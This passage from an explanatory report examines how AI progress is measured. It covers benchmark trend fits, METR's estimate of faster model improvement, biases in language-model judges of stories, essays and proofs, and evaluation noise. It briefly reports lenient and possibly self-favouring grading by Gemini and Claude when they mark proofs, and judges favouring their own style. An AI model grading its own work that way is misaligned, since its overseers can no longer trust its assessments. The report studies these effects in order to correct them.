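| Hyperbolic | y = s + r/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores. They then added one more result to the data, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison. They had decided in advance to rely mainly on the errors over the six months after each cutoff.

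Progress had sped up on the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, three of the four measures. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves with a steadily rising pace also predicted individual measures well, so it is unclear whether the pace changed once or is still rising. The split also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers already knew when reasoning models had appeared.

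In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI result and found that the record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When o1-mini was released, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the one for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

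This jump may explain why the earlier analysis put the bend in April 2024, before any of these reasoning models existed. That analysis required the two lines to meet. The two lines from September 2026 cross in early 2024 when extended, although neither group of models changed pace then.

The new trend has also passed one small test. It predicted a best score of about 166 for mid-September 2026, and Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 166. But the prediction's 90% interval ran from about 162 to 171, so a substantially faster or slower pace could also have produced a score within it.

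On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models much for the benchmark's unusual conditions, in which a model cannot try its code many times or look anything up. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in pace would have been hard to detect.

None of the study's four measures was a writing benchmark. Its evidence of acceleration comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where developers have worked hardest and programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. The study therefore gives no reason to think that models' fiction or essays have improved faster since 2024.

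Researchers could put stories on a similar scale. If each model's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula is e^θ, the chance that readers prefer model i to model j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where the rival model's strength takes the place of a question's difficulty. Two dates give only one rate of improvement, so finding an acceleration would require comparing models from at least three dates. The experiment in which seven students compared stories by GPT-4o and GPT-5 covers only two.

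### Anthropic's models since October 2025

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period begins close to the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, so METR's estimate would be a sign of a second acceleration on top of the first.

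Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the rate of improvement since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR considered an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up would be measurement error.

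Epoch AI's public scores show a similar change across developers. The highest ECI score rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026, also about 1.4 times as fast. But the scores at both ends of the second period are uncertain by several points, so the pace may not have changed.

The case for a lasting speed-up depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that results from public models alone could reflect a single step up from one model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot see it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up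 the Teams Building AI*, adds that most of the tasks had clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work, a limit that is especially important for writing.

### The dispute over the vertical axis

To say that progress has accelerated, researchers need a scale on which equal differences in score mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI provides one. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show how much better.

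The ECI uses the logistic function to set distances between scores, which makes the step from 99% to 99.9% on a test half as large as the step from 50% to 99%. With the normal distribution's S-shaped curve, it would be a third as large. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. He considers this a minor problem for the overall trend, although the choice of curve can change the apparent gap between two models.

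A larger problem is that the ECI assumes the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, we could learn little more from the scores than the order of the models. Suppose three models released a year apart have abilities of 0, 1 and 3, so the second gain looks twice as large as the first. Relabeling them 0, 1 and 2 would keep the same order but make progress look steady.

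Progress by much the same models can look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to chart it. Ho and colleagues found that a gain of one unit on their original scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Their trend of 0.55 units a year is a straight line on that scale, but it multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year.

Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, taking the logarithm of the time horizon, as Epoch AI did, would bring the scale closer to ability. Lewis points out that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would count for more than all earlier progress in AI, which Lewis finds implausible. Measured in doublings, the update was a gain of 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2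 and Opus 4.5.

Even a logarithmic scale for time horizons may distort some gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

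This correction does not obviously remove the 2024 acceleration. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, the horizon grew from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), so most of that growth was in the easy range. Later models had to complete harder tasks to extend their horizons, so correcting for difficulty would make their progress look faster by comparison.

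The longest time horizons are also uncertain because there are too few hard tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show where its limit was. An apparent speed-up at that point could have been a statistical artefact. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

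### Benchmarks that follow the models

Benchmark makers usually want to separate current models from one another, and developers train their models for many of the skills these benchmarks test. Lewis argues that this overlap could have produced much of the 2024 acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding these tests to the ECI would change what it measures and favour the new models, even if their ability in other areas was growing no faster.

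Lewis found that benchmarks published from 2024 onward discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. In principle, the slope in the formula corrects for this. In the earlier example, the steeper slope of the test with a = 3 would account for its faster rise, so the rise would not count as faster progress. The correction works only if the logistic curve fits both old and new benchmarks well, which he doubts.

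The agreement between the ECI and time horizons may also be weaker evidence than it looks. METR's tests combine very short software tasks with longer ones. Lewis found that the trend steepened around when models had mastered the short tasks and started making progress on the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models of different ability more sharply, steady improvement would look like an acceleration at that point. The ECI and the time horizon could then have the same measurement error.

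WeirdML fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination and its scores show no acceleration. But it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's conditions. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Recalculating the index using only older benchmarks would be one check, but models have saturated many of those, including MATH.

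The choice of benchmarks affects comparisons between models. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the main index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On a version limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had also found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

The way researchers divide up a benchmark can affect the index. If they split one into two similar halves and entered both, the same questions would count about twice as much. The index also keeps gaining benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes seven added in July. A rise in the index therefore mostly means that models are getting better at the kinds of task that researchers choose to include.

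### How frequent releases can look like faster progress

The best public score also depends on when companies release their models. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year. If the company releases it once a year, the public version is 6 points behind on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The switch therefore raises the public score by an average of 5.5 points, even though the internal model improves no faster than before.

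More releases also mean more chances for a lucky score. If ten equally capable models have scores with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. A period with many releases can also have more influence on a fitted curve, because each model adds a data point.

Epoch AI checked for these effects in its April study by preparing the data in four ways. The first used every model that set a record. The second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on each day. The fourth joined successive records with straight lines and read off a value for each day. In the example above, this method would show a steady 12 points a year under either release schedule.

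The main conclusions held for all four versions. The researchers also repeated the comparison after leaving out single results or, in the daily data, blocks covering a tenth of the period. Frequent releases are therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

The comparison depends on where the slower period begins. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it by 0.3 points. No later model has led for much more than three months. A trend that starts with GPT-4 therefore includes an almost flat first year, which makes later progress look faster by contrast. This may partly explain why Epoch AI estimates the earlier pace at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models since GPT-4, but at 8 points when the data start in 2021.

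## Graders of writing and proofs

Skilled readers of stories, essays and proofs are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use language models as judges instead. Newer models' scores can rise even when their work is no better, if it happens to have features that the judge scores highly. A judge that makes many random mistakes can hide a real improvement.

### From a story to a rating

The simplest method is for the judge to mark each story. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark by Lech Mazur that originally required 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words from each model. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone. Seven language models marked each story on 16 questions covering plot, originality and how well each element fitted in. A model's score was its average mark out of 10.

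That comes to 56,000 marks per model, so random mistakes largely cancel out, but adding more stories would not remove the effect of a preference that all seven judges share.

Creative Writing v3, one of EQ-Bench's model-judged benchmarks, combines rubric marks with pairwise comparisons. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers each of 32 prompts three times, and the prompts test areas such as humour, romance and spatial awareness.

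To turn wins and losses into ratings, EQ-Bench uses the Bradley-Terry model in its test of emotional intelligence. On the Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A has 1,600 points and B has 1,500, A should win 64% of the time. If B is also 100 points ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no judge has ever compared the two. A benchmark can therefore rank dozens of models without testing every pair, but a judge's errors about B also affect the estimated gap between A and C.

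### How often judges agree with readers

LitBench, by Fein and colleagues, tests the judges. It uses pairs of stories that people wrote in response to prompts on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, and counts the story with more upvotes as the better one.

Upvotes also depend on how long a story has been online, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes had been posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. The longer story still had more upvotes in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until long and short stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training judges and 2,480 for testing them.

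The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of the test pairs. Smaller open models agreed on 56% to 60%, not much better than chance. Two kinds of judge trained on LitBench reached 78%. Training a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, although written reasoning usually helps in mathematics.

Suppose two models are closely matched, and readers prefer the newer model's story 55% of the time. A judge that is right 73% of the time, whichever model wrote the better story, will pick the newer model in 0.73 × 55% + 0.27 × 45% = 52.3% of comparisons. This shrinks the newer model's lead from 35 Elo points to 16. The judge would rank the older model first about one time in three with 100 comparisons, and about 7% of the time with 1,000.

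Random errors of this kind make gains look smaller, and more comparisons can make up for them. A bias towards one model is worse, as the second column of this invented example shows.

| | Random error | Bias towards the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Readers prefer the newer model's story | 55% | 45% |
| Judge agrees when the newer model's story is better | 73% | 90% |
| Judge agrees when the older model's story is better | 73% | 59% |
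| Overall agreement with readers | 73% | 73% |
| Judge picks the newer model | 52% | 63% |

Both judges have the same overall accuracy, but the biased one puts the newer model about 90 Elo points ahead when readers prefer the older model. More comparisons would only make the wrong result look more certain. Adding judges helps only if they have different biases.

The 73% may also be too optimistic for comparing models, because LitBench's test pairs contain only human stories. In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used one of the trained judges to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared these, they preferred the story it rated best 56.4% of the time. That is a weak result for a choice between the top and bottom of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues count it as support for their judge.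 Part of the shortfall may come from disagreement among readers, which would limit even a perfect judge of average taste.

### When the scale changes

In 2026 Mazur's benchmark replaced its marks out of 10 with ratings from pairwise comparisons. Epoch AI now labels the old data "flawed" and no longer updates its copy, which holds the results published on 8 August 2025 for 50 models. The new ratings average zero across the models being compared, and the benchmark recalculates them whenever a model is added or removed.

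Suppose three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and a new model is rated 3 points above the best of them. If the average must stay at zero, the four ratings become 3, 0, −1 and −2. The three older models each lose a point, although their stories have not changed.

A mark of 8 out of 10 therefore has no equivalent on the new scale, and a graph joining the two series would show a meaningless jump or fall in 2026. A continuous record would require putting stories by the 2025 models through the new comparisons.

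The LLM Stats leaderboard for Creative Writing v3 mixes scores from different scales. Grok 4.1 Thinking is first with 1,721.9, which the site also displays as 172190.0%, and a Qwen3 model is third with 87.5%. Grok's score is an Elo rating and Qwen3's is apparently a rubric mark out of 100, so the roughly 20-fold gap between them doesn't show how much better Grok writes.

### EQ-Bench and Hemingway-bench

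The strongest criticism of EQ-Bench's judge comes from Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest. Surge says the judge for the creative writing test is based on Claude 3.7, and found that it agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. For a choice between two stories, this is worse than chance, though "as little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several results.

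In one of Surge AI's examples, the prompt asked for a story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time used four metaphors in its first five sentences. Several expert writers unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but EQ-Bench's judge chose the second-ranked model's story.

The judge had compared the stories on nine criteria, giving the better story up to five plus signs on each. Gemini's story won on two, avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload", with three plus signs in total. The other story won on the remaining seven, including coherence and originality, with 28 plus signs in total. The scores reflected the fault that put off the experts, but gave it very little weight.

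Surge AI's own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, ranks models using more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places. Expert readers are a better standard than one model judge, but these results cover a single group of models, so they do not show how fast models are improving.

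Style can sway human judges too. Surge AI criticises LMArena, a public site where users vote for the better of two replies, because voters often spend only a few seconds on each pair. They can miss errors such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena, recalculated the ratings to remove the effects of length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

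### Marking essays

Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The essays came from 125 students at three British universities, and examiners had already marked them between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tried many prompts on a fifth of the essays and used the best one for each model.

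The models chose the same degree class as the examiners, from five possible classes, for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The average, weighted by the number of essays, is about 44%. The researchers suspect Cambridge's figure was highest because its marks covered the narrowest range. If nearly every essay deserves the same class, a judge can look accurate by always giving that class.

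All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave several points less than the examiners to an essay the examiners had marked 75, and several points more to one marked 50. This would hide part of any improvement. If a judge gives 54 to an essay that deserves 50 and 70 to one that deserves 75, a gain of 25 points shrinks to 16.

The models also gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Each model gave similar marks when it marked the same essay again. The three models' marks were much closer to one another's than to the examiners', so averaging them would leave most of their shared bias in place.

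*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite bias on length. The researchers had six GPT and Llama models (the newest GPT model was GPT-5 mini) grade 5,269 essays by school pupils and learners of English. Compared with human markers, the models gave higher marks to short or thin essays and lower marks to longer ones with small errors in grammar or spelling.

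The two results can both be true, because each measures bias relative to a particular group of human markers. People marking school essays may reward length, since a longer answer often shows that a pupil had more to say. A grader that pulls marks towards the middle would also raise the marks of short, weak essays and lower those of long, good ones. So a correction for length that works on one set of essays could make the marks on another set worse.

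In schools, pairwise comparison has worked better than asking models to mark one piece at a time. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. Teachers made 133,983 choices between two pieces, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them, about as often as teachers usually agree with each other. In the company's earlier trials of marking pieces individually, models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus.

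No More Marking runs these assessments for schools, so it also has an interest in the result. The 83% is probably higher than a judge would achieve on stories by two leading models, because children's writing varies much more in quality and many of the choices are easy. Pairwise comparison removes the pull towards the middle, since there is no middle mark to give, but it doesn't correct a preference for longer texts.

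### Which way the biases push a trend

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases using altered versions of texts. It found Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several of them, even though that model is the best ready-made judge on LitBench.

Model judges may also favour text they can easily predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that this explains why models seem to prefer their own writing. If so, a model that learned to write less predictable fiction might score no higher with a model judge, or even score lower.

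Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training strengthens models' bias toward predictable stories. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, saved at several stages of training. They gave each model two stories and the start of a sentence naming the better one, then recorded the probability it gave to "A" or "B" as the next token. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed their preference for predictable stories. The results are consistent with a rise in that preference of at most about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most.

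Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. It also made them unreliable when asked which story was "more creative". One judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. All the judges passed the same check when asked which story was "better". These are small models, so the leading judges may not fail in this way, but the result shows why a benchmark should test the exact wording of its question on texts with an obvious winner.

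The effect of each bias on a trend depends on how the newer models differ from the older ones.

| Bias | Texts that benefit | Effect on apparent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually longer ones | Exaggerates it if newer models write more, hides it if they write less |
| Ornate style | Those with many metaphors and other devices | Exaggerates it if newer models use more of them |
| Familiarity | Predictable or typically AI-written ones | Hides gains in originality |
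| Order | Those in one position, first or second | Adds error unless the judge sees both orders |
| Pull towards the middle | Weak ones | Shrinks gains |

These biases can be strong enough to reverse a ranking. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by humans above those written by AI. A Qwen model that judged the same kind of work rated the human reviews at 310 Elo for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2 at 2,490. By the formula above, a human review would win about one comparison in 280,000 against GPT-5.2. The Qwen model agreed moderately well with the experts on which reviews covered the important papers, with a correlation of 0.55, so its worst errors were on questions that depend more on judgement.

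Model judges do much better when the questions have correct answers. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, converted five such benchmarks into open-ended questions and had judges compare the replies in pairs. The resulting model rankings correlated above 0.9 with rankings by accuracy, and style and judge bias had only minor effects. This result may not carry over to fiction, which has no correct answers.

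### The jury for the 2026 USAMO

Language models can now easily check a final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the judge for ArXivMath agreed with the true label on 99.65% of replies. A proof is harder to mark because pages of sound algebra can hide a single false step.

For the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. The researchers had to rewrite most of the schemes, some of which rejected valid proofs that differed slightly from the reference. Gemini also put all the proofs into a standard format to reduce the influence of style. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked each proof out of 7 and could run code to check calculations.

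When the three marks were close, the lowest counted, because the researchers had found that model judges tend to be too generous. When they were further apart, each judge read all three assessments and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted. People then reviewed every solution. The table shows how three models' scores would have differed with other graders.

| Author of the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone |
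|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Human review changed these totals by at most 0.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 42. This agreement slightly overstates the jury's accuracy, because the reviewers could read its explanations before deciding and may have missed some of the same errors.

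When Gemini and Claude graded proofs, most of their inflation over the human reviewers' marks seems to have been general leniency, with perhaps a little self-preference by Gemini, though six problems are too few to be sure. Each model added 11 to 12 percentage points to its own proofs, but Gemini added 19 to Claude's. Claude's proofs had lost more marks, which left more room for inflation. Gemini restored 44% of the lost marks on its own proofs and 36% on Claude's, while Claude restored 22% on its own and 23% on Gemini's.

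Lenient grading raises the scores of weak proofs most, so it tends to make progress look smaller. With Gemini as the only judge, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have been 29 points instead of 48. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order.

### Why fiction trends are more exposed

The best USAMO score rose by more than 70 percentage points in about a year. Even the most lenient judge in the table was off by 19 points, and no judge was off by more than 1 point on GPT-5.4. Grading errors of this size could change the measured rise but not account for it. People can also settle a dispute about a proof by checking the step in question, by hand or in Lean.

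Human graders have more trouble with proofs of new results. Experts reviewed the second round of First Proof in two days, a process that normally takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. They accepted proofs with minor flaws, so whether a borderline proof passed depended partly on who read it. Another group rereading the same proof could still find an error that the first had missed.

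The measured gains in fiction are much smaller, and there is no similar way to settle a disagreement. When seven students compared stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, they preferred GPT-5's about 60% of the time, while a panel of model judges chose GPT-5's in every pair. The judges may have detected a small but consistent improvement that the students' different tastes obscured, or they may have shared a bias toward something in GPT-5's style that most readers do not care about. These explanations imply very different amounts of progress, and more verdicts from the same judges could not show which is right.

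Researchers could narrow the range by giving the same experienced readers a mixed sample of stories of similar length from each generation of models. They would need to repeat this for every new generation, because a judge that agrees with readers about stories from 2024 may not agree with them about stories from 2026.

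## Prompts, tools and small samples

The same model's score can vary by several points, and sometimes by 25 or more. Some of this variation is chance, and the rest comes from the prompts, settings and tools that testers choose.

### Chance on a 30-question test

The AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model averages 50% and answers each question once, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, all of that error comes from the choice of questions.

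A model's answers also vary from run to run. Suppose it always solves ten of the 30 questions, never solves another ten, and solves the last ten half the time. The randomness of its answers then contributes a standard error of 5.3 points, and the choice of questions contributes 7.5. Averaging 16 runs cuts the error from random answers to 1.3 points but leaves the error from the choice of questions at 7.5, because every run uses the same questions. The combined error falls only from 9.1 points to 7.6.

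The choice of questions matters when a claim extends beyond the benchmark. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has wider error bars, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across all similar questions. The claim that models have become better at contest mathematics is about contest questions in general, so it is subject to the wider error bars.

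Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this error, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Suppose a newer model matches the older one on the easy and hard questions but solves the middle ten 80% of the time, for an average of 60%. After enough runs to average out the randomness of the answers, its 10-point lead has a standard error of 2.6 points if both models took the same test and 10.9 points if they took different tests. With different tests, the lead could easily be due to the newer model getting an easier one.

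*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the effect for typical pairs of models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method of comparison | Lead needed for statistical significance |
|---|---|
| Overall scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Overall scores, many answers per question | 8 points |
| Question by question, one answer each | 8 points |
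| Question by question, many answers each | 2 to 4 points |

Wang found that when models are compared on the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually affects the result more than the choice of questions does, so repeated runs help a great deal. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and the pattern may not hold for stories.

Even averaged scores vary on a test as small as the AIME. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 16 evaluations of one model on the 2024 AIME, each averaging eight answers per problem, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports scores from 20.4% to 23.3% in six evaluations of the same model on the 2025 AIME. A 2-point lead in a single evaluation is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

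### A retest of reported gains

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores depend on test conditions, using nine small reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the largest effects.

| What changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, over 20 runs | 15 points |
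| Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token | 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits the choice to the more probable tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster, over five clusters | 8 points |
| Evaluation software, over two packages | 4.5 points |

The paper describes the effect of the seed as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. But a score on 30 independently answered questions cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so 15 is more likely to be the gap between the best and worst runs. Chance also contributes to some of the other effects. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as in most of the study, five clusters would typically differ by about 4 points even if the hardware had no effect.

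Higher temperatures tended to raise scores but make them less stable. Models did best with a prompt written for mathematics and with their own chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Short limits on reply length lowered scores.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions, with settings tuned for each model and ten runs on each AIME. Many started from R1-Distill, a small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Their developers had added reinforcement learning and reported gains. Other developers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

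| Model | Extra training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | None (baseline) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion parameters | None (baseline) | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 15.7% |
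| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gains remained in the retest, as did most of those from supervised fine-tuning, including OpenThinker's. Open Reasoner Zero beat the ordinary Qwen model on five of the retest's six benchmarks.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also count STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, which may be too strict. They argue partly that the new models' averages fall within the range of R1-Distill's single runs, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than one run. STILL-3's 6-point lead on the 2024 AIME is about 2.6 times the standard error from run-to-run variation, so it is probably real for those 30 questions. Its 1.7-point lead on the 2025 AIME could easily be chance. The leads may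 differ because the model had already been exposed to the 2024 questions.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later reran several models with matched prompts, question versions and numbers of attempts, and found that some widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared. Reported and rerun scores on the 2024 AIME differed by 7.9 points for STILL-3 and 6.1 for Polaris-7B, though some of these gaps exist because the original developers used a different metric.

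Testing a finished model many times does not show whether its training method works reliably, because another training run could produce a better or worse model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that researchers would need about 16 training runs with each of two methods to confirm a 5-point gain from reinforcement learning, and about 99 with each to confirm a 2-point gain. Very few researchers do this many runs.

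These retests cast doubt on small gains by small models, but they do not explain the largest jumps. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 62 points higher than GPT-4o, a gap about four times the largest effect that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for any single test condition.

### When testers get less than a model's best

Poor test conditions can make a model score well below its ability, a problem researchers call underelicitation. Dekoninck and colleagues describe several cases from running MathArena. They caught most before publication, but some temporarily affected the public leaderboard.

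The largest effect with a published size was on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming problems. In September 2025 MathArena allowed each model 20 tool calls per problem, such as running code, which was plenty for the models of the time. A few months later a user suggested that the scores of some open models were too low, and MathArena found that these models often came close to the limit. When it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

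The old 20-call limit was fair in that it applied to every model, but it made the benchmark test whether models could solve problems within that limit, which few users would care about. Closed models gained less from the change because they had followed the instruction to stay within the limit more closely.

| Model | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | The words "think step by step" in the prompt made it stop reasoning too early | Remove the phrase |
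| Gemini 2.5 Pro | It rarely put its final answer in the required box, so the grading program had trouble finding it | Ask it to reformat the answer |
| GPT-OSS | Early online services ran it at medium reasoning effort whatever the setting | Run it locally |
| GLM | A server cut off requests that took several minutes, so hard problems failed | Receive the reply piece by piece |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It often ran out of tokens on hard problems | Use a setting that the software advised against |

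Another fault made the code-running tool report that C++ programs had taken almost no time, even when they had run for two minutes. Gemini 3 Pro responded as if its programs were being cut off and began running C++ through the Python tool instead. The fault affected only a few answers.

A normal score on one benchmark does not rule out such problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost perfectly on the 2026 AIME with the same setting that held it back on harder questions. MathArena's researchers now try to reproduce a developer's results before publishing their own. This catches many faults, but it only works when the developer has published a comparable result. It may also catch more faults that lower scores than faults that raise them, because researchers are more likely to look for errors after a disappointing result.

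Prompts can matter even more in creative work. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, collecting 100 replies from each model to each prompt. The choice of model explained 41% of the variation in originality, the choice of prompt 36%, and particular pairings of model and prompt 12%. The remaining 11% was variation between replies by the same model to the same prompt.

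The prompts varied widely. One told the model to act as a highly creative person, while another only added spelling mistakes. A narrower set would probably have explained less of the variation. An automatic scorer rated the ideas, and the task was to list uses for a bottle, which is very different from writing a story. Still, if a benchmark changed its story prompt between two generations of models, readers could mistake the effect of the new prompt for better writing.

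### Tools and harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, lets it use tools, and controls what is kept when a conversation grows too long. Until August 2026, models answered MathArena's ArXivMath questions without tools. Since then, each has run in its recommended coding harness, such as Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Claude Fable 5.1. The models can use Python and the mathematics program SageMath, but not the internet, where they could find the papers containing the answers.

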